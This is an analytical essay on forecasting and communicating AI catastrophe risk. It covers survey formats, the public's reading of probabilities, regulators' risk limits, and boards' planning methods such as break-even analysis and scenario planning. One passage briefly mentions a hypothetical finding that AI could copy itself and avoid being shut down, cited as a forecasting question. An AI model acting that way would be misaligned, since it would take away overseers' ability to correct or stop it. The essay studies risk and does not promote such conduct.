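In the last row, no catastrophe happens within the decade, but the listener should put much more trust in the forecaster who gave the higher risk, because he was right about AGI. She could not learn this from the two overall figures. The method works because these forecasters disagree only about timing. If both gave AGI a 50% chance, but one put the chance of catastrophe after its arrival at 20% and the other at 2%, AGI's arrival alone would not help her choose between them.

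### Whether smaller harms can stand in for the missing evidence

Tetlock's newer project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, has AI systems forecast losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives to a tenth of the world's population. Harford sees an advantage in this range, because people can observe the smaller losses and may learn from them about the larger ones.

Asteroid researchers learn about large impacts from small ones, but AI harms so far are a much less reliable guide to catastrophe. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal compares them with terrorist attacks, which are numerous enough to show a trend in death tolls. AI has caused too few deaths to establish one. Any trend would also describe today's technology, while people who fear extinction are worried about technology that does not exist yet.

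A few small disasters could provide little evidence about how likely a global catastrophe is. LEAP's threshold for a major harm event is 50 deaths, and a global catastrophe means about 800 million, 16 million times as many. If disasters become half as frequent with every tenfold increase in deaths, about one in 150 disasters that kill at least 50 people would kill 800 million. If they become a fifth as frequent, the ratio is about one in 110,000. A handful of small disasters would be too few to distinguish these two patterns, and disasters caused by a superintelligence might not follow either.

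Forecasts of smaller harms could instead show which forecasters understand AI. But superforecasters, who have generally given lower figures for catastrophe, thought a major harm event slightly more likely than LEAP's experts did. Such an event would therefore be slight evidence that superforecasters understand AI better.

Signs of dangerous abilities may be more useful than death tolls. The sceptics in the institute's 2023 project gave only about a 1% chance that METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. They therefore expected to learn little from the question, but Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that such a finding would raise the sceptics' estimate of existential risk from 0.1% to 1%.

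Any substitute has to be both easy to check and closely related to what people fear. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects to forecasts of extinction, but they found it hard to meet both requirements there too. In 2024, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that AI would match human intelligence before 2040, as measured by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought the definition was too weak to mean much for policy.

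Others would keep forecasting large disasters but stop judging them by whether they could cause extinction. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* criticises a 2025 study by the research organisation RAND that looked for ways AI could cause extinction. The study set nuclear war aside because the world has too few usable warheads to kill everyone, though such a war could kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people. A government has good reason to prevent such a war even if some people would survive it.

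When a forecast gives a separate figure for each scenario, as LEAP does for slow and rapid progress, a reader can combine the figures with her own view of progress and revise the result as she sees what happens. Figures with and without a proposed law would be more useful to a government, which needs to know how much the law would reduce the risk. All of these figures are still judgements made without past cases to draw on, so the objection that nobody can justify them remains.

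Better evidence would not guarantee action either. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (2026) cites a 2019 report that warned of a respiratory pandemic killing 50 to 80 million people and estimated that preparing for one would cost most countries $1 to $2 per person per year. Governments did not prepare adequately, even though the warning was based on well-understood risks. The summer's attacks by AI agents also drew far less attention than Coxon's resignation. Supporters of using extinction figures can cite that contrast, but it shows only that such figures attract attention, and Narayanan and Kapoor think they draw it away from better-founded dangers.

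### Whether refusing a number hides one

Officials must decide what to do about AI whether or not they publish a probability. If they weigh a precaution's cost against the harm it would prevent, their decision implies a view of the risk. The precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the harm of a catastrophe multiplied by the probability of catastrophe and by the share of that probability the precaution removes. The table illustrates this with invented costs and effects.

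| Precaution | Share of the risk removed | Cost as a share of the harm | Worth taking if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests and incident reports | 10% | 1/100,000 | 0.01% |
| Limits on releasing powerful models | 20% | 1/1,000 | 0.5% |
| A long halt to development | 50% | 1/20 | 10% |

Another reader of Hanania's article argued that a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance call for much the same response. That is right for the first two precautions in the table. Someone who puts the chance at 2% and someone who puts it at 20% should support both, though they would disagree about the halt. The sceptics in the 2023 project, whose median estimate was 0.12%, would support the tests but oppose the limits on release.

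Narayanan and Kapoor warn that this kind of calculation can justify almost anything. If the harm includes the loss of everyone who might ever live, the cost of any precaution is tiny by comparison, and even a very small probability is enough to support a halt. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible loss is infinite. Officials can avoid that result by counting only people alive today, but even then, a 1% chance of 800 million deaths amounts to an average of eight million deaths.

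A government that declines to act on a risk may still think the risk is serious. A jury can acquit a defendant it thinks is probably guilty, because the law requires stronger proof before the state punishes anyone. Similarly, a government might think catastrophe has a 5% chance and still decide that it cannot ban a technology on evidence its citizens could reasonably reject. That reason applies to coercion, but dividing a research budget between AI, pandemics and nuclear security doesn't restrict anyone's freedom. Officials who set that budget must judge which dangers deserve more money.

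Officials who will not give an estimate can still be asked for a threshold. A minister who opposes limits on releasing powerful models could say how high the risk would have to be for her to support limits, and what evidence would persuade her that it was that high. She would then only have to say whether she thinks the risk is above or below that level, without choosing between 2% and 20%.

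## What people understand when they are given a probability

Experiments show that people misread probabilities given as either numbers or words, so anyone who publishes a risk figure for AI has to consider how readers will interpret it. How a researcher asks for an estimate can also change the answer enormously. The most extreme known case comes from a survey about human extinction.

### Two per cent or one in 30 million

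Alongside the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates through the online platform Prolific. They came largely from the UK and the US, according to Bridget Williams, who wrote up part of the tournament with the institute. They estimated, in percentages, how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100 and how likely AI was to cause it. Their median estimate for extinction caused by AI was 2%, between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris that he first wondered whether the tournament had taught him anything he couldn't have learned from random people on the internet.

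The institute then went back to the same group and showed them ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), dying from a lightning strike in a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Participants then chose a value for X to complete the phrase "1-in-X chance".

| How people answered | Extinction by 2100, any cause | Extinction by 2100, caused by AI |
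|---|---|---|
| As a percentage | 5% | 2% |
| As "1 in X", after seeing examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The estimate for all causes fell by a factor of 750,000 and the one for AI by a factor of 600,000. The change matters for any cost-benefit analysis. A 2% chance of losing eight billion people amounts to an average loss of 160 million lives, and a 1-in-30-million chance to an average loss of about 270.

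The institute changed several things at once, so it is unclear why the estimates fell so far. People answered in odds instead of percentages, saw examples of rare events, and were asked a second time, which may have suggested to them that their first answers were too high.

The format alone could have had a large effect. To express 1 in 30 million as a percentage, someone has to write 0.0000033%, which few people would think to do. In the "1 in X" format, they only have to add zeros.

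The examples also seem to have affected people's answers. In later work, the institute removed the rarest events from the list, and several people chose whichever event was now the rarest. They may have been choosing the bottom of the list to mean "very unlikely", in which case their answers reflect the list more than the probability they had in mind. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he was not sure how to interpret these answers.

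An experiment with four groups could separate the effect of answering in odds from the effect of seeing examples of rare events. Two groups would answer in percentages and two in odds, and only one group in each pair would see the examples. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* suggested a different test with two groups. One would see rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and the other would see everyday events as odds, such as a 1-in-6 chance of rolling a five. The first group should give lower estimates if examples of rare events lower people's answers, and the second group should if odds do.

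Examples can also raise an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez how likely someone in the US was to die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she decided that stings probably killed slightly more people than lightning did, and she more than tripled her estimate.

So neither 2% nor 1 in 30 million is a reliable measure of what the public believes. The same may be true of experts' estimates. When Karger gave the interview in 2024, the institute had not tried the second format on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees expected a smaller effect on them, because most experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. But even if the second format lowered experts' estimates by a factor of only a thousand, instead of 600,000, their 3% would become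 0.003%. titotal reports an even wider spread among AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years, which ran from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

Researchers can compare formats by asking people about rare events whose true frequency they know, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges, and checking which format produces the most accurate answers. Pavel Atanasov, who works with the institute, was leading a large experiment of this kind. After a few hundred participants, some formats seemed to give more accurate forecasts than others, though Karger warned that the result might not hold up.

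Karger also recalled a podcast interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, was asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction. She said that as an optimist she would lean towards a low estimate, and then gave about 15%. Khan offered as reassurance a figure that may be higher than the "more than 10%" Hubinger gave as a warning. A listener who hears only the number could easily mistake one attitude for the other.

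### A 30% chance of what

People may also disagree about what a percentage refers to, even when they are used to hearing it. In a survey published in 2005, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked pedestrians in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. To a meteorologist, it means that when conditions are like today's, it rains the next day three times out of ten. New York was the only city where most people chose this meaning. In the European cities, the most common answer was that it would rain 30% of the time, and the second most common was that it would rain over 30% of the area.

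Gigerenzer and colleagues concluded that forecasters should say which class of events a percentage refers to. No such class exists for AI catastrophes, but a speaker can still prevent likely misunderstandings. For example, a person who hears "a 10% chance that AI kills humanity" might think a tenth of people would die, or that a tenth of experts expect extinction.

Specialists make this kind of mistake too. The Forecasting Research Institute first presented LEAP's 23% as the chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but it was the share of panellists expected to choose that scenario. A footnote described a third quantity, the chance that panellists would choose the "rapid" scenario as the best match.

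A panellist's probability of rapid progress can differ from her forecast of the share of the panel that will choose the rapid scenario. Suppose she thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario, and if it doesn't, she expects 10% to choose it anyway. Her average forecast of that share is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 10%, or about 28%. If she had forecast a share of 23% under the same assumptions, her probability of rapid progress would have been only about 16%, since 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.16 ≈ 0.23.

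The institute corrected its wording but defended the question, because in 2030 it will be able to count the panel's votes and score the forecasts, whereas people may still disagree about whether progress was rapid. But it is still unclear from the correction which question each participant had in mind. The item was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster later admitted that he had misread it.

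### Words without numbers

A speaker who avoids percentages has to use words, and people interpret those even more loosely. Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's Office of National Estimates, described an example in 1964. In 1951 his office had written that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Kent meant a chance of about 65%, but when he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

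Intelligence analysts still commonly write their forecasts in words, although many people who use forecasts prefer numbers, according to *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) tried to make verbal forecasts more precise by fixing the meaning of each phrase. In its reports, "very likely" means a probability of at least 90% and "unlikely" means at most 33%.

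David Budescu and colleagues tested the IPCC's scale of probability phrases on members of the public in 24 countries and published the results in 2014. Readers took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so their estimates were too low for "very likely" and too high for "very unlikely". Their estimates were closer to the intended meanings when the numerical range appeared beside the phrase.

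Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, compared words, numbers and both together in an experiment with 1,202 people. Numbers, with or without words, conveyed the intended meaning better than words alone on all three measures, and also helped people distinguish low probabilities from high ones. If an AI researcher thinks extinction has a 2% chance and calls it "very unlikely", her audience may therefore think the chance is much higher.

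Words do have the advantage of suggesting what to do. A doctor who says "there is a chance the treatment will work" seems to recommend it, while one who says "it is doubtful" seems to advise against it, even if both mean 30%. In the second experiment of *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019), words conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than they conveyed the probability, while numbers conveyed the probability more clearly than a recommendation.

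When a forecaster gave an event a low probability, she kept more credibility by using a number if the event happened, and by using words if it did not. For high probabilities, the choice between numbers and words made no difference. A researcher who gives AI catastrophe a low probability might therefore seem more credible if she avoids numbers, as long as no catastrophe happens, but her audience would know less about what she thinks.

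When a probability is given in both words and numbers, the two also need to match. In September 2026, Broad and Metz wrote in *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process* that scientists rate the threat of a pandemic that kills most people as "low, if not zero". They then cited Toby Ord's estimate of a 1-in-30 chance of an existential catastrophe from a pandemic within 100 years, which some readers would call low but nobody would call zero.

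### Whether uncertainty and warnings backfire

Experts sometimes leave out a range because they fear that admitting uncertainty will make the public trust them less. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in five experiments, published in 2020, with 5,780 people in total. One of the experiments ran on the BBC News website. The researchers added uncertainty to reported facts on subjects such as migration and global warming, either as a numerical range or in words. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only a little, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words.

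This is a good reason to publish ranges for AI risk, but the experiments covered much milder uncertainty. A reader given a migration estimate of 230,000 to 260,000 still knows roughly how many people came. If she is told that the risk of extinction from AI is somewhere between well under 1% and more than 50%, she might conclude that nobody knows anything. That would be closer to the truth than a single unexplained 10%, but she might trust the source less.

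Warnings about extinction could also distract people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three experiments, published in 2025, with 10,800 participants in the US and the UK. Some participants read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. People in every group worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

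These results weaken the claim that talk of extinction crowds out other concerns, at least immediately after people read a headline. They cannot show how months of coverage would affect the attention of journalists or legislators, who have limited time. Hoes and Gilardi also varied the kind of story but not the percentage or the date, so their experiments do not show whether people respond differently to "10% within the next decade" than to "AI could wipe us out".

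A risk can also worry people for reasons unrelated to its size. James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz that people tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones. Driving feels safer than flying partly because the driver is in control, but it isn't safer. AI is new, and most people don't understand it or feel in control of it, so it would probably alarm them even if experts gave low estimates. However, people's tendency to fear new technology is not evidence that AI is safe.

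### What the public already believes

People who hear a forecast about AI may already have a view, but polls measure these views in different ways, so their results are hard to compare. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, and offered no suggestions. In 2023, the polling company YouGov let people choose up to three causes from a list.

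| Cause | Named without prompting, 2024 | Chosen from a list, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear war or weapons | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI or robots | 9% | 17% |

People chose AI almost twice as often when it was on a list as when they named causes of extinction themselves, even though they picked fewer causes overall from the list. Rethink Priorities suggests that some people may never have thought of AI as a cause of extinction but find it plausible when a poll mentions it. Others may have thought of it but felt silly bringing it up. These polls predate the resignation posts of September 2026, which may have changed the size of both groups.

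The 9% is the share of people who named AI, but it is also easy to misread as the probability they gave it. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans in an earlier survey for the probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100, the median was about 15%, though the most common answer was about 1%. In another of its polls, which offered verbal options, 66% said extinction from AI within ten years was "not at all likely". For the next 50 years, 46% gave that answer, so the median answer was the next category up, "only slightly likely". The polls covered different people and deadlines, but the gap between "only slightly likely" and 15% is similar to the one in Khan's answer.

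*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* points out that the audience surveyed at the Harvard event picked from ranges, while the AI researchers in a separate survey could type any number.

*When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports one of the few detailed surveys of when the public expects advanced AI. Between June and October 2024, 1,026 people in Sweden responded, about a quarter of the random sample invited. Participants first said whether AI would lead to each of six developments. Those who expected a development then chose the period in which they thought it would happen.

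| Development | Within ten years | Later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 57% | 25% | 17% |
| A major increase in unemployment | 28% | 13% | 59% |
| A major deterioration of democracy | 28% | 11% | 61% |
| A major improvement in living standards | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| AI that does all jobs as well as humans | 13% | 15% | 72% |
| Superintelligence beyond human control | 10% | 25% | 66% |

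More Swedes expected an uncontrollable superintelligence than expected AI to do every job as well as a human. Taken literally, this is odd, because a superintelligence should be able to do at least the mental part of any job. Perhaps people thought of nurses and hairdressers when they read "all jobs". Fors Connolly and colleagues note that AI researchers also give much later dates when asked about occupations instead of tasks, so the wording may have made the Swedes more sceptical.

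The yes-or-no format also hides uncertainty. Someone who thinks AI has a 40% chance of learning to do every job has to answer no and is counted under "never". If everyone in the "never" column gave it a 30% chance and everyone else gave it 70%, the average probability would be about 41%, but a newspaper could still report that 72% of Swedes think it will never happen.

Among Swedes who expected an uncontrollable superintelligence, those who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly tended to expect it slightly later, while older people tended to expect it sooner.

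Members of the US public on the LEAP panel expected less from AI than the experts did in 71% of comparable forecasts. They expected generative AI to assist with 10% of work hours by 2030, while the experts expected 18%. They gave a 43% chance that AI would matter at least as much as electricity by 2040, compared with the experts' 63%. A forecast of transformative AI "in five to ten years" therefore reaches many people who expect much smaller changes and may take it as sales talk unless the speaker gives reasons for it.

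### One per cent a year and the limit for a factory

People may interpret an AI risk figure by comparing it with risks that governments regulate. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year as intolerable for members of the public living near a hazard such as a chemical plant. Hubinger's 10% over a decade is about 1% a year if the risk is constant, or roughly a hundred times that limit. An extinction would kill everyone, so each person's risk of dying from it equals the probability that it happens. The arithmetic is therefore correct, but the two figures are different in kind.

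The risk figure for a chemical plant is based on equipment failure rates that the regulator can check, while the 1% is one researcher's judgement. When other people's judgements are converted to a constant yearly rate in the same way, some are above the limit and some are below it.

| Source of the extinction estimate | Risk per year | Compared with 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, over 10% in a decade | More than 1 in 95 | More than 100 times the limit |
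| AI experts, 2022, 3% by 2100 | About 1 in 2,600 | 4 times the limit |
| College graduates, 2022, answering in percentages | About 1 in 3,900 | 2.6 times the limit |
| Superforecasters, 2022, 0.38% by 2100 | About 1 in 20,000 | Half the limit |
| The same college graduates, answering in odds | About 1 in 2.3 billion | Far below the limit |

The college graduates would find AI intolerable or perfectly acceptable depending on the format of the question, and no regulator would license or close a plant based on such inconsistent answers.

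The limit also assumes that deaths occur separately. If each of Britain's roughly 69 million people faced a 1-in-10,000 risk, about 6,900 would die in a typical year, and the country would survive. A risk of extinction would kill nobody in most years, but everyone if it occurred. The HSE already treats large accidents more strictly and has proposed that one killing 50 or more people should be less likely than 1 in 5,000 a year. If the permitted frequency kept falling in proportion to the number of deaths, an accident that killed eight billion people would have to be rarer than 1 in 800 billion a year. Nobody could show that a new technology met that standard, so it would rule out all of them and wouldn't help a regulator choose among them.

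The rule for large accidents applies to one industrial site, while AI forecasts cover a whole technology worldwide. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, which is about 4% a year. That is about 200 times the limit for a single site, 1 in 5,000 a year, but a thousand independent sites that each just met the limit would together have an 18% chance of at least one such accident in any given year.

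A safety regulator's limit on risk is a decision about how much danger to accept, not an estimate of the danger. Britain tolerates some risk from chemical plants because people want the plants' products, and operators below the limit must still reduce the risk further where the cost is reasonable. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines the highest probability of AI doom that a government acting for everyone's benefit would accept in return for faster economic growth. That probability depends on how much people value growth and survival, which no safety regulator has decided for them.

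The comparison does support a narrower point about who has to provide evidence. A plant operator must show that the risk is below the limit. If its only evidence were a survey of staff opinion, the regulator would refuse permission whether the average estimate was 1% or 0.001%.

### One figure, rewritten

A newspaper could summarise LEAP's 2026 forecasts under the headline "Experts see 5% chance of AI catastrophe". That headline would leave out the deadline, the size of the catastrophe and the assumption of rapid progress, and readers might think the 5% was calculated from past cases.

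The experiments suggest several changes to the statement. It should describe the event and say whose opinion the probability represents, because people disagree about what a percentage refers to. It should use numbers instead of relying on words like "unlikely" or "serious". It should also include the forecast for slow progress, which shows how much the probability depends on the assumed pace of progress and probably won't reduce trust much. If the statement also gives the chance that no catastrophe happens, readers are less likely to mistake the figure for a prediction of disaster. It can give both percentages and odds, since nobody knows which format people judge better for probabilities of this size. But it should leave out comparisons with lightning strikes and other rare events, which could push readers' own estimates up or down.

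In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts how likely AI is to kill more than 10% of the world's population, over 800 million people, within a five-year period by 2050. If AI can match or outdo the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030, the middle answer was 5%, or 1 in 20, which leaves a 95% chance that it does not happen. If AI in 2030 is still an assistant to human workers, the middle answer was 1%, or 1 in 100. These numbers are the experts' personal judgements, because there are no past cases from which to calculate the risk.

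## How boards and managers can plan with these forecasts

Even a well-worded forecast is hard for a company's board to use, because the dates lie at or beyond the end of the period most companies plan for, and the worst outcomes are too large for the methods companies use to manage risk. Boards can do more with the forecasts by turning them into questions about smaller events and by looking for decisions that would have acceptable results whether AI advances quickly or slowly.

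### Dates at the edge of the plan

Companies usually set budgets for one year and strategies for three to five. Transformative AI that arrives "in five to ten years" would come at the end of a five-year strategy or after it, so managers can accept that forecast and still leave AI out of plans that run to 2029. But wide forecasts also include earlier years. Toby Ord's, for example, gives a 10% chance that transformative AI arrives within the first three years.

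People also rank risks differently over different periods. For the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), more than 1,300 experts rated the severity of global risks. "Adverse outcomes of AI" came 30th over two years and fifth over ten, the largest rise of any risk. A company strategy that runs to 2030 ends between these two dates. The World Economic Forum thinks the experts either saw AI's harms as distant or counted them under other risks, such as misinformation, which came second over two years. When the experts chose the risk most likely to set off a global crisis in 2026, AI came eighth, but only 4% chose it.

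Directors who look only a year ahead worry mostly about the economy. Their top concern was economic volatility in *Boards prioritize strategic execution, technology and people heading into 2026* (2025), from NACD, the US association of company directors, and a downturn in Diligent's *What Directors Think 2026* (2026). In *BDO 2026 Board Survey* (Jaeger, 2026), boards expect keeping pace with AI and other new technologies to be their biggest challenge. These answers are compatible because a recession could cut next year's sales and AI could change what the company can sell in 2032.

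### Where a risk register breaks down

Many companies keep a risk register, a list of things that could go wrong. Managers score each item for likelihood and impact, multiply the two scores, and deal with the highest results first. On five-point scales, an outage at a software supplier might score 4 × 3 = 12, a flooded office 2 × 3 = 6, and an AI catastrophe 1 × 5 = 5. The catastrophe ranks below the flood because the impact scale stops at 5.

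Using money instead of points creates a different problem, because two risks can have the same expected loss even if the company can do far more about one than the other. If a company is worth $500 million and its managers put the risk of extinction at 1% a year, the expected loss is $5 million a year, the same as for a 50% chance of losing $10 million in an outage. A $200,000 backup arrangement that cuts the chance of the outage loss from 50% to 20% saves $3 million on average. If the same $200,000 lowered the chance of extinction by one in a billion, it would save the company an average of 50 cents. A reserve fund or insurance policy would not help after an extinction either.

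This calculation counts only the company's own loss. Directors may still want to address the danger to everyone else, for example by asking AI suppliers for evidence of safety testing or by supporting industry-wide rules. They would have to justify this on public-interest grounds, since they can't usefully rank that danger in the risk register.

Government risk registers have a similar limit. Britain's 2023 *National Risk Register* scored most risks over the next five years and deliberate attacks over two. Its highest category for deaths covered anything above 1,000, so an event that killed everyone would score the same on deaths as one that killed 2,000. The government treated AI mainly as a "chronic" risk, a long-running problem that it assesses separately from sudden emergencies.

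### Events a company can prepare for

A company can prepare for AI disasters that it would survive. Answers from LEAP's experts imply about a 16% chance of a major harm event by 2031, which is within the period a five-year strategy covers. For most boards, the events worth planning for are automation of the company's own tasks, the loss of an AI supplier, a cyber incident and a new law.

General forecasts are a poor guide to automation within one company because AI's abilities vary so much between kinds of work. Managers can learn more by giving an AI agent a sample of last month's tasks and having staff check the results. Managers should count the checking time, since an agent that completes most tasks may still save little if someone has to check every one.

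A company can lose its AI supplier because the supplier fails, withdraws a model or pauses it after a safety incident. Hiring a second supplier gives limited protection, because one event could stop both. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident at any leading developer could bring sweeping regulation of the whole industry. If each of two suppliers had a 10% chance of stopping its service during a year, and the two risks were independent, the chance that both stop would be 1%. If half of each supplier's risk came from an industry-wide halt, it would be about 5.3%. A company could keep urgent work going in more of these cases if it had staff who can still do that work by hand, or an older model that runs on its own computers.

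*The Board’s Role In Governing AI, Agents And Beyond* (2026), by the law firm A&O Shearman, recommends that boards work out where they control their AI and where they depend on others. It also warns that moving too slowly is one of the biggest risks, because competitors may use AI better.

The effects of a cyber incident depend heavily on what the company has allowed its AI agents to do. Market Business News' *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* gives the example of a purchasing agent. Letting it read a supplier's catalogue is a much smaller step than letting it place orders. Placing orders calls for a spending limit, a record of each order and a way to interrupt the agent. Those precautions make sense whatever the directors believe about AGI.

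Companies can plan for new laws more easily than for AGI forecasts, because legislators usually publish a bill long before it takes effect and specify the date. But rules differ between countries, so a company that sells in several may have to switch off a feature in one or add human approval there. Before signing a contract, it should check whether the supplier can do this.

### A $20 million purchase

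Suppose a company that processes invoices for other businesses can buy an automated system for $20 million. The system would save $4 million a year for ten years. Money that arrives later is worth less because the company can't invest it in the meantime, so the finance director discounts the savings at 8% a year. The first year's saving is then worth about $3.7 million today, and the tenth year's about $1.9 million. Together, the ten years of savings are worth $26.8 million today, which is $6.8 million more than the system costs.

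The directors worry that better AI will make the system worthless after year five. The first five savings are worth $16.0 million today, so the company would then lose $4.0 million. If *p* is the chance of this happening, the purchase breaks even on average when

6.8 × (1 − *p*) = 4.0 × *p*, which gives *p* = 6.8/10.8 ≈ 0.63.

The directors only have to judge whether *p* is above or below 63%, which they can do without agreeing on its exact value or on a date for AGI.

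Directors with very different AI timelines can still vote the same way. Suppose one director gives an 80% chance that AI able to do most office work will exist by the end of year five. If it does, she sees a 70% chance that it will have made this system worthless by then. She doesn't go higher because clients may be slow to change. If it doesn't, she sees a 10% chance that an ordinary rival product will have made the system worthless. Her overall probability that the system will be worthless is therefore 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 10%, or 58%. A colleague gives such AI only a 20% chance of arriving by then but agrees with her about everything else, so his overall probability is 22%. Buying has an expected gain of about $0.5 million on her figures and $4.4 million on his, so both should vote to buy.

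The break-even chance depends on how soon the system might lose its value. If AI made it worthless after year three, the loss would be $9.7 million and the break-even chance would fall to 41%. If the system lasted seven years, the company would still come out $0.8 million ahead, so a forecast that AI will replace the system in eight to ten years is no reason to reject it. The board should also ask how the finance director chose the 8% rate. If she raised it to allow for the system becoming obsolete, adding *p* counts that risk twice. A company that would go bankrupt after a $4 million loss should not decide on the average alone.

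The board can also negotiate an exit clause. Suppose that for an extra $1 million now, the supplier agrees to take the system back at the end of year five for $5 million, which is worth $3.4 million today. The clause would cut the loss in the bad case from $4.0 million to $1.6 million and the gain in the good case from $6.8 million to $5.8 million. The break-even chance of the bad case would rise to 78%. The clause is worth buying if the chance of using it is above 1/3.4, or 29%, so it is worth buying on the first director's forecast but not on her colleague's.

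If AI makes the system worthless for this company, it probably does the same for the supplier's other customers. They would all claim refunds at once, and the supplier might not be able to pay. A bank guarantee would make the refund clause more reliable.

### Scenario planning

The break-even method suits a decision with one main uncertainty. For larger decisions, such as which business to be in, directors may be unable to agree on the probabilities or on how AI would affect the company. Planners call this deep uncertainty and have developed several methods for it.

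An accurate forecast can still lead a company to prepare for the wrong future. Harford retells a story from the strategist Kees van der Heijden about a large maker of mainframes, room-sized computers shared by many users. The firm's planners had carefully forecast total world demand for computing power, but they had not thought seriously about what kind of machine would supply it in the 1980s and 1990s. Even if the total was right, much of the demand went to smaller machines that the company did not make. *Scenario Planning*, an article in the *MIT Sloan Management Review*, similarly lists IBM and Digital Equipment Corporation among the companies that missed the full impact of the personal computer.

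Scenario planning is meant to prevent this mistake. Duus's *Strategic scenario construction* describes it as creating several alternative pictures of the future for a firm to consider when it chooses a strategy. The invoice company could do this as follows.

The directors first choose a question and a date, such as what the company should sell in 2032. They then separate trends they expect in any case, such as clients using more software, from developments that could go either way, and pick the two uncertain developments that would affect the company most. One might be whether people still need to check AI's work. The other might be whether clients hire a specialist or run the AI themselves, which is the kind of question the mainframe maker missed. Combining the two possible outcomes of each gives four scenarios.

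| | Clients hire specialists | Clients run the AI themselves |
|---|---|---|
| AI needs checking | Much the same business, with fewer staff | Clients send only disputed or unusual invoices |
| AI works unaided | A few large firms compete on price | Almost nothing left to sell |

Next, the directors write a short history of how each scenario came about and look for contradictions. A scenario in which AI works unaided could not include a law requiring a person to approve every payment, so they would have to drop either the law or the unaided AI. Finally, they test the current strategy in all four scenarios and look for changes that would help in several. Training staff to settle disputes, for example, helps in both scenarios where AI needs checking. A forecast of the number of invoices in 2032 could be right in every scenario, so the directors could not use it to work out which one they were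 in.

It also matters who writes the scenarios. Duus distinguishes the case where a planning department writes them and management then has to accept them. Managers may find it easy to dismiss scenarios they did not help write.

### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed a more mathematical method, robust decision making. Analysts start with the options, rather than with an agreed forecast as is usual, and use a computer model to test each one in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They look for the conditions under which an option fails, change the option to deal with them, and run the model again. They prefer an option that does reasonably well in most futures to one that is best in the most likely future.

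A company can do a small version by hand. Suppose the invoice company could also rent the system for $3.2 million a year, with a minimum term of five years. The table shows what each choice is worth today, in millions of dollars, depending on how long the system stays useful. Regret is how much less a choice is worth than the best choice in the same future.

| System stays useful for | Buy | Rent | Do nothing |
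|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | −9.7 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 5 years | −4.0 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 7 years | 0.8 | 4.2 | 0 |
| 10 years | 6.8 | 5.4 | 0 |
| Largest regret | 9.7 | 2.5 | 6.8 |

Renting is the most robust choice. It is the best option if the system lasts five or seven years, and if the system lasts ten, it leaves the company only $1.5 million worse off than buying. Its weakness is that if the system lasts only three years, the company would pay rent for two more years after it stopped using it. The board can try to negotiate a minimum term of three years, which would let renting gain $2.1 million even in the worst case shown. The supplier would probably ask for a higher rent in return, and the board could recalculate the table with the new price.

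Analysts using the full method would vary many other factors besides the system's useful life. They might change the size of the savings and add a rise in the supplier's prices, a six-month suspension and a law requiring human approval, testing every combination.

The result still depends on which futures the analysts include. Suppose renting were unavailable, so the board could only buy or do nothing. With the three-year case in the table, buying has a maximum regret of $9.7 million, against $6.8 million for doing nothing, so doing nothing looks safer. Without that case, the maximum regret from buying falls to $4.0 million, and buying looks safer. Someone therefore has to decide whether the three-year case is plausible enough to include, which is a judgment about probability.

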